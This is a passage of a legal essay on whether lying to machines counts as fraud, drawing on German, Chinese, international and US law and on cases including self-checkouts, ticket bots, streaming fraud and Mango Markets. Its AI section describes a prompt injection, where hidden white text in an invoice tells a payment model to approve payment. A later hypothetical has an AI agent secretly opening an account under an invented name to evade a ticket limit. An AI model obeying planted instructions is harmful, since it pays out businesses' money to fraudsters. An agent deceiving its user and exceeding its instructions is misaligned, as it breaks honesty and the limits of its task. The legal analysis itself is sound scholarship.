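The outcome then depends on how attentive the imagined clerk is, as the 2001 case shows. In late 1999 a woman obtained a forged identity card. She opened accounts at four banks under a false identity and overdrew them with no intention of repaying the money. The loss was about 23,000 marks. She twice withdrew cash from machines with a card that one of the banks, Postbank, had issued to her. The trial court convicted her of computer fraud for these withdrawals.

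A respectable argument supports that conviction. A customer who asks for cash at a counter implies that the account is in credit or that she will repay the overdraft, and a clerk who believes her is deceived. But the BGH objected that this clerk looks after all of the bank's interests, which the machine does not do. The proper comparison is with a clerk who considers only the questions that the computer checks. The computer checked whether the woman was within her withdrawal limit, which she was, but not whether she was creditworthy.

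The court also pointed to a milder offence that the same 1986 statute had created for people who abuse cards that are rightfully theirs. Attempting that offence is not punishable, and convicting these cardholders of computer fraud would have defeated the point of the milder rule. The woman counted as a rightful cardholder even though she had lied about her name to get the card. That lie was ordinary fraud because people at the bank had believed it, so she was still criminally liable. The BGH conceded that its reading would leave some abuses at a bank's own machines unpunished and left those to the legislature.

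Hilgers and others who favour imagining a more attentive clerk reply that the comparison with fraud is pointless if the clerk checks only what the machine checks. Section 263 protects people who assume, without checking, that a transaction is in order. If section 263a does not give the same protection to an owner who has replaced those people with a machine, part of the gap in the law remains.

An earlier BGH decision also fits poorly with the narrow clerk. In *1 StR 157/94* (1994), a player had used an unlawfully obtained copy of a gaming machine's program to empty the machine by playing it. He knew from the program when to press the buttons, which were available to any player. The BGH held that he had exerted unauthorised influence on the process. Hilgers lists the decision as authority for the will-based reading, which it fits because no operator wants to play against someone who already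 knows the outcome. A clerk who checked only what the machine checked would have seen coins and button presses, and would not have been deceived about either. An attentive clerk might have wrongly assumed that the player was gambling like everyone else.

Under the narrow approach, some card misuse is not computer fraud. The BGH held in *1 StR 412/02* (2002) that someone who receives a card and PIN from the account holder does not commit computer fraud by withdrawing money against their agreement. It went further in *4 StR 672/25* (January 2026), which involved bank cards taken in a robbery. The robber's accomplice used them the next day at a petrol station and a tobacconist's, tapping a card on the reader each time without entering a PIN. The lower court called this computer fraud, but the BGH disagreed because someone who only taps a card makes no statement about being entitled to use it,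 so there is nothing equivalent to a deception. A 2020 ruling from Hamm, discussed in Heghmanns's *Kontaktloses Bezahlen mit EC-Karte ohne PIN-Abfrage*, had reached the same result.

Hours after the purchases, the accomplice tried to withdraw €500 and €200 from a cash machine with one of the same cards. The BGH left her conviction for attempted computer fraud in place. For the purchases, the trial court must consider lesser offences, such as altering data, and establish what the man and his accomplice understood about the data on the cards.

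The fewer checks an automated verifier makes, the less its owner can rely on section 263a. A bank that waives the secret number to save customers time also loses some criminal-law protection, probably without knowing it. Cryptocurrency is an extreme example, since a blockchain accepts any transfer made with the right key. *Strafbarkeitslücke beim Kryptodiebstahl* (Nadeborn and Rädecke, 2025) discusses the first published German decision on the unauthorised transfer of such assets. In that decision, the Higher Regional Court in Braunschweig held in September 2024 that the transfer was not a crime. Obtaining the key may still be a crime, depending on how the person did it.

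### A newspaper's barcode

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm decided the best-known self-checkout case in 2013. A customer took a copy of *Playboy*, scanned the barcode of the *W.A.Z.*, a cheaper daily newspaper, paid the newspaper's price and went past the till with the magazine. The court held that this was theft, although it looks like a textbook example of computer fraud.

*Übung im Strafrecht für Vorgerückte* (Pawlik and Hefendehl, 2015), an exam solution from the University of Freiburg, works through nearly identical facts with a football magazine and a different newspaper. The customer did not change the program. He also did not enter incorrect data, since the barcode he scanned belonged to the newspaper and the till displayed the newspaper's correct price. One can argue that the data were incomplete because he withheld the magazine's barcode, and Hilgers notes that Fahl, a commentator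 on the Hamm case, took that view.

Whether the customer uses data without authorisation again depends on which hypothetical clerk the till is compared with. The till matches a barcode with a price and does not check which article the customer is holding. A clerk who checked no more than that would be told the price of a newspaper and would not be deceived. A real cashier would be deceived, because she would assume that the barcode came from the article in front of her. Pawlik and Hefendehl choose the clerk with the till's limits, but accept that the other answer is arguable.

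Even with the more attentive clerk, the case for computer fraud has another weakness, because the offence requires the data process itself to cause the loss and the scan only displayed a low price. The shop lost the magazine when the customer carried it away, which he could have done without scanning anything. Hilgers uses the attentive clerk but still rejects computer fraud for this reason in a variation where the customer sticks a €10 notebook label on a €400 games console. The counterargument is that scanning and leaving should be considered together, because the customer scanned something only to look as if he was paying.

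Most self-checkouts have an employee nearby, and a prosecutor might argue that she was the person deceived. Pawlik and Hefendehl doubt that this works. Shops install these tills to save on staff, and one employee cannot watch every item change hands. She supervises the area and does not decide to hand over each item.

That leaves theft, which depends on whether the shop consented to the customer taking the magazine. The Hamm court held that a shop with self-checkouts consents to customers taking goods only if they operate the till properly, as far as an observer could tell. A customer who scans one article and takes another has not met that condition. In the case of the brother's card, the bank's consent also had a condition, entry of the correct PIN, but the sister had met it. Another relevant difference is that a cash machine hands over the money, whereas customers at a self-checkout take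 the goods themselves.

The hotel chain cannot rely on the offence of theft, because the wholesaler did not carry anything away. In the tracking tag version, the payment follows directly from the reading, so the obstacle to computer fraud at the self-checkout does not arise. The coordinates are as accurate as the newspaper's barcode, and the case therefore depends on the dispute about the clerk, who has made no mistake if he only compares coordinates with an address, but has been deceived if he takes the tag's arrival to mean that the furniture has arrived.

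### Theft or fraud in China

Chinese law has no separate offence of computer fraud, so courts have to choose between theft and ordinary fraud. The choice attracted national attention with the case of Xu Ting, a security guard in Guangzhou. In April 2006 he discovered that a faulty cash machine deducted only 1 yuan from his account for every 1,000 yuan it paid out. Although his account held only about 177 yuan, he made 171 withdrawals, took about 175,000 yuan and left the city.

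In November 2007 the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court convicted him of stealing from a financial institution and sentenced him to life in prison. After a public outcry the provincial high court sent the case back. In March 2008 the Guangzhou court again found him guilty of theft but reduced the sentence to five years and a fine of 20,000 yuan.

Xu used his own card and PIN and requested the sums he wanted, so it is hard to identify anything false that he entered. This makes his case a poor test of whether machines can be deceived, although it started much of the debate. He might well have escaped conviction in Germany under the BGH's 2001 reasoning. A rightful cardholder does not use data without authority, and the BGH also thought that the bank intends to transfer ownership of the notes to him, which rules out theft.

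In spring 2008, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting authority, ruled that a person who finds someone else's credit card and uses it at a cash machine commits credit card fraud by impersonating the cardholder. The ruling rests on the assumption that a person can impersonate someone to a machine. Under the Criminal Law, however, stealing a card and then using it is theft. The same withdrawal can therefore be fraud or theft, depending on how the person got the card.

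Zhang Mingkai, a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects the prosecutors' view. Fraud requires a victim who makes a mistake and then decides to hand something over, and Zhang argues that a machine can do neither. In his view, the bank has not agreed to pay a stranger, so a stranger who gets its money out of the machine is stealing it. He adds that if machines could be deceived, the boundary between fraud and theft would disappear, because one could also describe opening a lock with a false key as deceiving the lock.

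Liu Xianquan, of the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, answers that a cash machine is more than a lock because its programmers gave it some of a bank clerk's tasks, such as identifying a customer and deciding whether to pay. In his view, it carries out these tasks on the bank's behalf, so a person who exploits its failure to identify him is doing what a fraudster does to a clerk. This argument becomes stronger as AI systems take over more of those tasks. Such progress does not affect Zhang's position as long as the system has no beliefs or will of its own. A practical drawback of Liu's approach is that somebody must decide how capable a machine has to be before it can be a victim of fraud, and a software update could change which offence a defendant commits.

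### Definitions without a deceived person

Article 8 of the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, defines computer-related fraud without mentioning deception, error or a human who handles the transaction. The offence therefore does not depend on whether a machine can be deceived. A person commits it by intentionally and without right causing someone else a loss of property through any input, alteration, deletion or suppression of computer data, or any interference with a computer system. The person must also have a fraudulent or dishonest intent to gain an economic benefit.

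Article 6 of EU Directive 2019/713, on fraud with non-cash means of payment, is similar but narrower. It applies only when the accused brings about a transfer of money, monetary value or virtual currency that causes an unlawful loss, and does so by interfering with an information system or by introducing, altering, deleting, transmitting or suppressing data without right. Moving someone else's cryptocurrency with a key one has no right to use seems to fit this description. The Braunschweig decision is therefore hard to reconcile with Germany's duties under the directive, unless another German offence covers the same conduct.

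Article 13 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, largely repeats the Budapest wording. It also covers deception through a computer system that causes a person to do something they would not otherwise have done. Because one offence covers both deceiving a person and manipulating a machine, a prosecutor would not have to establish whether the person or the machine made the decision.

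Under these texts, much depends on how "without right" is interpreted. The wholesaler had the right to send delivery readings, but not false ones, and a national court would still have to decide which of these facts matters. All three instruments also require intent, so none of them covers a false reading that an agent produced and no human intended.

### When the machine is an AI model

German courts developed the imagined clerk for machines with a short list of checks. In 2001 the BGH could describe in one sentence what the cash machine checked. If the hotel chain replaced its payment program with an AI model that reviewed readings, invoices and emails to decide whether to pay, even the model's developer could not list everything that affected the decision. The model might withhold a payment because an invoice was oddly worded, then pay a similar invoice a day later.

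A court could run the model again with truthful input and see whether it still paid, much as Judge Seymour considered what Renault's computer would have done with correct information. German law already uses a similar comparison to decide whether someone influenced a data process at all. According to the HRRS headnotes of a BGH decision on gaming machines, the result counts as influenced if it differs from what a proper run of the program would have produced. If a model's answers vary, a court would probably need to run it many times and would get a probability. The comparison would establish only that the input made a difference, whereas the hypothetical clerk is used to establish that the input was a kind of lie.

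An AI model may make the clerk comparison easier to apply to ordinary lies. The model works with much the same material as a human employee, so a clerk who checks only what the model checks is no longer very different from one who checks what a person would. In the tracking tag example, if the chain has instructed its model to establish from all the documents whether the furniture arrived, even the narrow clerk has to consider that question, and the tag leads him to the wrong answer.

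Comparing the computer to a human clerk is much less useful when the input misleads a model but would not mislead a person. An invoice might contain an instruction to approve the payment, written in white text on a white background. A human clerk would overlook the instruction, or notice it and call the sender. Either way, he would not pay because of it. Similarly, someone can alter an image so that a model misclassifies it while people see nothing unusual. On the fraud-specific reading, a sender who gets money this way could argue that he has not committed computer fraud because his method works only on computers. The catch-all variant may not cover such cases either, since the BGH applies the comparison with fraud to the whole of section 263a.

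A court that wanted to convict could use the will-based reading, under which the hidden instruction is unauthorised because no business wants its payments to depend on one. The computer-specific reading might also cover it if the chain had configured its model to ignore instructions in invoices. Or the court could imagine a clerk who obeys any instruction he finds on an invoice. But that clerk would simply behave as the model does, so imagining him would no longer help the court decide whether the sender did anything comparable to fraud.

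Many businesses will keep an employee in the process to approve what the model recommends. Under the same HRRS headnotes, a loss can still follow directly from the data process if a person merely carries out its result, without authority to decide and without checking the content. Such an employee does not turn computer fraud into ordinary fraud. If an employee reads the file and decides for herself, deceiving her falls under section 263. A German court would have to determine which kind of employee the hotel chain had, and her job description may not be enough to establish this if she approves several hundred payments a day.

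## Ticket bots and fake music listeners in American courts

German and Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a machine can be deceived. In two American cases about lies to automated checks, prosecutors avoided that question by naming the company behind the machine as the victim. The software posed as concertgoers in one case and as a musician's audience in the other. Both cases ended in guilty pleas. Between the two cases, Congress passed a law against ticket bots that does not require that a person be deceived.

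### Wiseguy Tickets

Between 2005 and 2008, a company called Wiseguy Tickets bought seats from Ticketmaster and other online sellers and resold them. The sellers offered tickets to the public first come, first served, and did not want to sell to automated programs. To keep programs out, Ticketmaster's website used CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people can read and software supposedly cannot. Wiseguy's software solved them in fractions of a second. It also imitated human responses, including mistakes, and the company disguised its purchases so that they seemed to come from many different buyers.

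Prosecutors said Wiseguy obtained 1.5 million tickets and made more than $28.9 million in profit, Newsday reported. For one Bruce Springsteen concert, it got 220 of the 440 best seats offered to the public.

In March 2010 the US Department of Justice announced 43 counts, including one of conspiracy, against Kenneth Lowson, Kristofer Kirsch, Joel Stevenson and Faisal Nahdi. The four asked Judge Katharine Hayden, in New Jersey, to dismiss a revised indictment that charged them with conspiracy, 25 counts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and 17 counts of wire fraud. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2013) later filed her opinion, *United States v. Lowson*, as an exhibit in another hacking case.

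Wire fraud requires an electronic message that furthers the scheme, but the message itself does not have to be deceptive. Prosecutors based ten of the counts on the software's CAPTCHA answers and automated orders for Springsteen tickets, and the other seven on emails about running the business. The alleged lie was the wider pretence that thousands of separate fans were buying the tickets.

According to the prosecutors, this pretence deceived Ticketmaster into selling tickets it would otherwise have refused to sell. The opinion mentions no employee who believed it. Wiseguy did lie to some people, such as landlords it misled about its business, but they were not selling tickets. Judge Hayden held that the indictment sufficiently alleged an intent to defraud, and she did not discuss whether a machine can hold a false belief. The prosecutors' claim that Ticketmaster would have refused the sales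 is close to Judge Seymour's test in *Renault v FleetPro*, except that the test concerns what the program would have done rather than what the company would have decided.

The defence focused on whether the sellers had been deprived of property. Wiseguy had paid for its tickets, so prosecutors could not easily argue that Ticketmaster had lost money. They alleged instead that the scheme deprived the sellers of their position as exclusive distributors, their right to set the terms of sale, and their goodwill with the public. The federal appeals court for the region had earlier held that banks have no property right in a fair chance to bid for a deposit contract, but that a testing company has a property right in deciding who may sit its exam. Judge Hayden declined to choose between these precedents before hearing evidence about how the sellers ran their businesses.

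*Kousisis* has since made this easier for prosecutors, because the victim need not lose money. Today, a prosecutor with the facts of *Lowson* could probably name the tickets as the property without relying on the seller's goodwill.

On the CFAA counts, the defendants argued that they had at most broken Ticketmaster's terms of service, a matter for a civil suit. The digital rights group EFF supported them, warning that websites could otherwise use criminal law to enforce their terms against competitors. Judge Hayden took this argument seriously. A California judge had recently thrown out a CFAA conviction that rested only on a breach of a website's terms. But Wiseguy had allegedly also defeated barriers in the website's code. The defendants called those barriers "red herrings" that were just terms of use in another form, and the judge wanted to see at trial how they worked.

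A CAPTCHA fits the later *Van Buren* test fairly well, since it is a gate meant to stay closed to programs, though an unusual one because any member of the public could reach the page behind it. The two sides disagreed about whether Wiseguy had obtained any "information", as nine of the counts required. Wiseguy's software had assembled a map of the best available seats. The defendants said anyone could look up the same seats, and the prosecutors replied that the map was "confidential in the aggregate".

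Judge Hayden refused to dismiss the indictment in October 2010. Her decision gives only limited support to the view that deceiving a machine can be a crime, because a judge at that stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to the offence. Lowson, Kirsch and Stevenson pleaded guilty the next month, so she never decided the questions she had postponed.

### The BOTS Act

Congress removed most of those questions for ticket sales in 2016 with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. The Act makes it illegal to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a ticket seller uses online to enforce its posted ticket limits or its rules on the order of purchase. The government doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, that the seller lost property, or that the buyer's access was unauthorised. The Act also covers people who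 resell tickets they knew or should have known were obtained this way. It is a civil law, enforced mainly by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

Despite its name, the BOTS Act can apply when people buy the tickets themselves. The FTC alleged that Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through accounts that concealed who was buying. The firm used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert that had a limit of six per buyer. Some accounts were in invented names, but others used the names and addresses of the firm's employees. The BOTS Act requires only that such an account got the firm past the limit, whereas a fraud prosecutor would have to explain what was false about using an employee's real name, perhaps by arguing that it implied a separate customer.

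For years the FTC hardly used the Act. Robertson's *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots* reports that the first cases came in January 2021, against three brokers who had bought over 150,000 tickets and were fined a total of $3.7 million. In March 2025 President Trump ordered stricter enforcement, and within months the agency announced a second round of action against brokers and then sued Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company (Relix, *StubHub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Settlement*). In the broker case, the FTC accused Key Investment Group, a Maryland firm, of illegally buying hundreds of thousands of tickets, including thousands for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour (CBS News, *Thousands of tickets to Taylor Swift and other events illegally resold*). The National Consumers League welcomed the suit but noted that it was only the second time the FTC had enforced the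 Act in nearly a decade.

The Elite Events case followed in July 2026 (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). It covered more than 2,400 events. The proposed settlement set a penalty of over $10.7 million, but the firm and its owners could not afford that and will pay $300,000 unless they turn out to have lied about their finances.

A much larger case began on 15 October 2026, when the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, and three of its executives. *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026) reports that the claims are under the BOTS Act and the FTC's general statute. The government alleges that REPS has spent more than $1.3 billion on tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million in profit. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One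 Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports that REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets for one Beyoncé concert in Kansas City. The 2021 cases and the Elite Events settlement together come to $4 million, which is unlikely to deter a business of that size.

The suit against Live Nation will test how far the Act applies beyond the people who evade the controls. That October, Houghton (2026) reported in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* that the company argues the FTC is distorting the law to punish Ticketmaster for what outside brokers did. The dispute is about whether Live Nation is responsible for other people's evasion, and neither side needs to show that a machine or a person was fooled.

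### An audience of programs

Michael Smith was a North Carolina musician with few songs and no large audience. From 2017 he set up thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, most of them under false names, and used software to play his music on them around the clock. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes his calculation from October 2017 that 1,040 accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent a play, that was $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

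Platforms become suspicious when an unknown song has an implausible number of plays, so Smith needed many songs to spread the plays across. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of computer-generated tracks. Smith released them under random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball". In February 2024 he wrote that his catalogue had earned $12 million from more than four billion plays since 2019. Prosecutors put the fraudulent royalties at more than $10 million.

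Streaming platforms generally pay a share of their revenue into a pool, which musicians and songwriters share according to how often people play their work, so every fake play moves money from other musicians to the owner of the song. The platforms and royalty organisations received the false data, but much of the loss fell on people who had never dealt with Smith.

The accounts did play the songs, and the platforms counted the plays correctly, but the plays falsely implied that someone had chosen to listen. Prosecutors could point to contracts that made this implication explicit. One distributor, a company that delivers music to the platforms, prohibited plays that did not represent "bona fide end-user listening". Smith had accepted terms like these, and in March 2023 he promised another distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. Terms of service were an awkward basis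 for the CFAA charges in *Lowson*, but here they helped to prove a lie, because a person who accepts a rule while planning to break it makes a false promise. In 2025, a judge acquitted the cryptocurrency trader in the Mango Markets case of wire fraud, partly because the platform had no comparable terms.

Smith also lied to people. When a distributor warned him in 2018 about suspicious plays, he replied, "There is absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever!" The next year he gave similar denials to another distributor and to one of the platforms. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that pays songwriters their streaming royalties, stopped paying him. His representatives told its staff that he did not manipulate plays and that his works were "human-authored".

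These denials matter when judging the case as a precedent. Smith lied to keep the money coming, and the people he lied to, unlike the hotel chain's bookkeeper, could still stop later payments. A prosecutor at trial could have presented the jury with a conventional fraud on people as well as the billions of fake plays.

Smith's arrest became public in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to a wire fraud conspiracy, for which a judge can impose up to five years. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). On 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

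Smith was sentenced to eighteen months in prison, though prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes the arguments. Smith's lawyers said that the scheme had little effect on other musicians and that the publicity was deterrent enough. The prosecutor stressed how long the scheme had lasted and that Smith had lied when the platforms questioned him. The judge called the fraud "extremely serious". None of them disputed that inflating an automated count can be wire fraud. The case therefore shows that a court will accept a plea on that basis, but not how the theory would fare on appeal.

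### Lying to the company or defeating its machine

In *Lowson*, the prosecutors treated getting past the barriers in Ticketmaster's code as unauthorised access, and posing as thousands of fans to obtain tickets as fraud. The defendants replied that this was a single course of conduct described in two ways. They had a point in their case, since the same software did both, but the two wrongs can occur separately. Someone who finds an unguarded route to a sales page gets around the seller's controls without telling the seller anything. The wholesaler's agent gives the hotel chain false information when it sends the 14:02 reading through a valid login, but it doesn't get around any control.

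What the machine checked matters less for a charge of lying to the company than under the BGH's comparison with an imagined clerk. Smith's platforms could not tell a listener from a program in billions of cases, but this did not weaken the charge because their rules and contracts showed what mattered to them. By the same reasoning, a clerk who knowingly sent a false reading to the hotel chain's program would risk a wire fraud conviction even if the program paid on any reading with a matching order number.

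Under the BOTS Act, a buyer who evades the software a seller uses to enforce a posted ticket limit is liable even if everything he typed was true. If the seller has no technical means of enforcing the limit, the Act doesn't apply because there is nothing to circumvent. Basing liability on the control makes the law easier to apply, but it also means that Congress has to write a new law for each market it wants to protect, since the BOTS Act doesn't cover streaming services or hotel chains.

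Wire fraud law and the BOTS Act also treat an AI agent differently. Suppose a fan tells an agent to get eight tickets to a concert with a limit of six, and the agent opens a second account in an invented name without telling her. A wire fraud prosecutor would look for evidence of people discussing how to avoid detection, as in the cases of Lowson and Smith, and would find only a request for eight tickets. The FTC would have a better argument under the BOTS Act, because the Act's ban on circumvention does not mention intent to deceive. But the Act applies to a "person", so a court would have to decide whether the fan, or the company that supplied the agent, had circumvented anything.

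## Mango Markets and the manipulated price feed

Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading platform, in October 2022. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and two other crimes, but the trial judge then acquitted him of wire fraud because, in the judge's view, the prosecution had not proved that he told the platform anything false. Mango Markets had no terms for him to accept, whereas Michael Smith had accepted terms that banned fake listeners, which helped prosecutors show that billions of plays were deceptive even though they were counted correctly.

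### A lender with no loan officer

Mango Markets ran on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Users deposited cryptocurrency and other users borrowed it. No employee reviewed applications or asked what the money was for. The programs lent against the value of the borrower's holdings on the platform, which were the only security for the loan.

The platform had its own token, MNGO, and offered a contract called a perpetual, which is a bet on the token's price with no expiry date. A buyer takes a "long" position and gains when the price rises, while a seller takes a "short" position and gains when it falls. Even paper gains counted as collateral for a loan. The program priced MNGO by averaging its price on three other exchanges, so anyone who could move those prices could also change how much the program would lend.

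On 11 October 2022 Eisenberg, who was in Puerto Rico, began by depositing about $5 million. He used one Mango Markets account to buy MNGO perpetuals and another to sell the same contracts, so any gain in one account would be offset by a loss in the other. He then bought large quantities of the MNGO token itself on the three exchanges, which drove up its price and the value of his long position.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trader's first account buys 100 million contracts from his second at 4 cents each, and he then pushes the price to 40 cents. The first account has a paper profit of $36 million and the second has an equal loss. If the program assesses each account separately, he can borrow against the profit and abandon the loss.

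Eisenberg borrowed against his long position and, minutes later, sold MNGO on the same exchanges. The price crashed, his short position gained value, and he borrowed against that too. Within about half an hour, he had withdrawn more than $100 million of other users' money, nearly everything on the platform. By then the collateral behind the first loan had lost most of its value, so he had no financial reason to repay the loan.

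Four days later, he wrote on Twitter that what he had done was a "highly profitable trading strategy" made up of "legal open market actions" (WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*). He later returned about $67 million under a settlement with the platform's governing body (TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*).

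Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department called this its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency, meaning manipulation through real trades on a public market. At trial in April 2024, his lawyers argued that the platform had allowed every trade, so he had broken no law. Prosecutors replied that he knew he was committing crimes: "The more he pumped, the more he could steal" (Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*). The jury convicted him on all three counts.

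Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) quotes the lawyer Jonathan Schmalfeld, whose reaction to the verdict anticipated the argument that later succeeded. He pointed out that Eisenberg had dealt only with an algorithm and had not lied to anybody, and added that Eisenberg "didn't even lie to the machine."

### Two alleged lies

A federal judge can overturn a jury's guilty verdict if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. Judges rarely do so, but Judge Arun Subramanian did on 23 May 2025 in *United States v. Eisenberg*.

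The prosecutors had alleged that Eisenberg implied two falsehoods. They said he represented that he was borrowing when he used the platform's "borrow" function, though he had no intention of repaying. They said he also represented that his collateral was valuable, though he had inflated its price himself.

Judge Subramanian rejected the first because he found no evidence that Mango Markets asked its borrowers to promise anything. As WilmerHale summarises the opinion, the platform had no rules or instructions about borrowing, no ban on manipulation, and no formal requirement to repay a loan or keep enough collateral behind it. In the judge's view, the prosecution had only a word on a screen, and the platform could just as well have labelled the function "access collateral" or "utilise assets".

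The judge read an everyday word strictly. He accepted that it conventionally implies repayment, but he wanted evidence that it had that meaning on this platform. In the House of Lords case, the diner implied that he would pay, even without a notice requiring payment, because everyone knows how restaurants work, and most people also know how borrowing works.

On the second alleged falsehood, he wrote that Eisenberg had not represented anything untrue, because the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral".

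The word "actual" is open to objection, because the quoted price of MNGO at its peak was largely the result of Eisenberg's own buying, and he could hardly have sold a position of that size for anything near it. In that sense the collateral was never worth what the program calculated. But the program averaged the current trading prices on three markets and did not try to estimate what a sale would bring. Nobody had typed in a false number or interfered with the feed.

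The scheme therefore resembles the case of the courier who carries the tracking tag to the hotel without the furniture. In such cases, only what the measurement implies could be false, and Judge Subramanian held that the measurement of Eisenberg's collateral implied nothing beyond its price.

### Interest rates and cancelled orders

To decide what an act implies, the judge compared two earlier cases about traders who had tried to move a price.

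In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the wire fraud convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders. The case concerned LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated each day from large banks' estimates of the rates at which they could borrow from other banks. The traders had asked the colleagues who submitted Deutsche Bank's estimate to raise or lower it slightly, because small changes in LIBOR made their own positions more profitable. But the submission rules asked at what rate the bank could borrow, and the government had not proved that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. If it could have, the submissions were true, even if they were chosen to benefit the traders.

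That reasoning helped Eisenberg. If a court must compare a statement with the question it answers, prosecutors have trouble when the platform had no question for him to answer. His purpose in buying MNGO might show that he was a manipulator, but it could not make up for the lack of a statement.

*United States v. Chanu* (2022) was the better precedent for the prosecutors. Two traders in precious metals contracts placed large orders they meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. The orders made it look as if demand or supply had changed, and other traders adjusted their prices. The defendants argued that the orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have traded on them. The Seventh Circuit upheld their wire fraud convictions because a person who places an order implies that he is willing to trade.

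Judge Subramanian distinguished *Chanu* because the exchange in that case banned orders of this kind. Traders there could assume that an order on the screen was serious, but Mango Markets users had no comparable rule to rely on.

The distinction is sound, but it relies heavily on the exchange's rules. An order to buy gold would probably imply a willingness to buy gold even if the exchange had no rule about it. The ban makes that implication easier to prove. Under the judge's approach, the absence of a ban is nearly enough to decide that there is no such implication, at least when the trader is dealing only with a program that reads prices.

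Written terms can also count against a victim. WilmerHale discusses *United States v. Bogucki*, in which a judge in California acquitted a bank's former head of currency trading. Because the client's agreement with the bank disclaimed any special duty of loyalty, no reasonable jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that the client was reasonably influenced by what the trader said. The client lost the protection of fraud law because of that agreement, even though it was a company with staff who listened to the trader and could ask questions.

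### Would a human lender have been deceived?

Eisenberg might have escaped even if he had dealt with a person rather than a program. Suppose a man spends a week buying up every second-hand watch of a certain model, until the price in the trade listings has risen tenfold. He takes one to a pawnbroker, who looks up the price, lends him half of it and asks no questions. The man never comes back, and the price collapses.

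The man has a good answer to the first alleged lie. People who pawn things may choose to forfeit them, so taking the money is not a promise to come back for them. The second is harder to answer. The watch is genuine, and the pawnbroker looked up the price himself. American law generally does not require people bargaining at arm's length to volunteer what they know, but it does punish half-truths, and a jury might think that offering the watch at the listed price was one. Lawyers would argue about this case much as they argued about Mango Markets, even though the pawnbroker, unlike Mango's software, has a mind.

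Unlike the program, the pawnbroker can testify at trial about what he assumed. He can tell the jury that he took the listing to reflect ordinary buying and selling, and that any customer would know this. Nobody at Mango Markets assumed anything about Eisenberg's collateral when the loans went through, so prosecutors had to find the assumption in the platform's published rules, and the judge found no such rules. Fraud was still legally possible without a human lender, but prosecutors had no lender who could testify about what the transaction implied.

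The BGH's test, which imagines a clerk who considers only what the machine checks, leads to a similar result. At Mango Markets, that clerk would have averaged three prices correctly.

The ruling is less helpful to the furniture wholesaler. The 14:02 reading is an outright falsehood, so the lack of rules at Mango Markets is irrelevant to it. The tracking tag version is closer to Eisenberg's case, but the hotel chain's contract with the wholesaler requires it to pay for goods it receives, so a tag reading plainly implies that the goods arrived with the tag. A supplier who knew the truth would have trouble claiming that he had reported only the tag's location.

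### "Code is law"

The acquittal delighted people who believe that "code is law", meaning that users of blockchain software may do anything the software permits. DL News' *‘Code is law’ just won in court in victory for DeFi* announced that the idea had prevailed. ("DeFi", or decentralised finance, is the industry's name for financial services run by smart contracts.)

The opinion is narrower than that headline. Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025), in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, read the opinion as based on the lack of a false statement, not as an endorsement of "code is law". They also suggest that false representations were impossible because the platform was automated. The judge did not go that far, and he rejected a similar argument on another count.

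Eisenberg had argued that what he represented to a "permissionless and automatic" program could not influence its decision to lend. If this materiality argument were right, hardly any lie to an automated verifier could be fraud, because a program that follows a fixed formula never decides anything in the ordinary sense.

Judge Subramanian addressed materiality in considering the commodities fraud count. That offence covers a "manipulative device" as well as false statements, so the prosecutors did not need to prove a false statement. The judge held that manipulation can be material to an automated formula if it changes the formula's output. Eisenberg's trades raised the average price, which increased the amount he could borrow.

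*United States v. Rigas* (2007), an older case about human lenders, supports this. The Second Circuit considered loans to Adelphia, a cable television company whose founding family had misreported its finances. The loan agreements set the interest rate by a formula based on the company's debts, and the court treated a misstatement as material where it could change the rate. The banks did not need to evaluate the debt figure, because the formula converted it into a rate. A program that applies a formula to a false delivery reading works in much the same way, which makes materiality one of the easier elements to prove against the wholesaler if the other elements are present.

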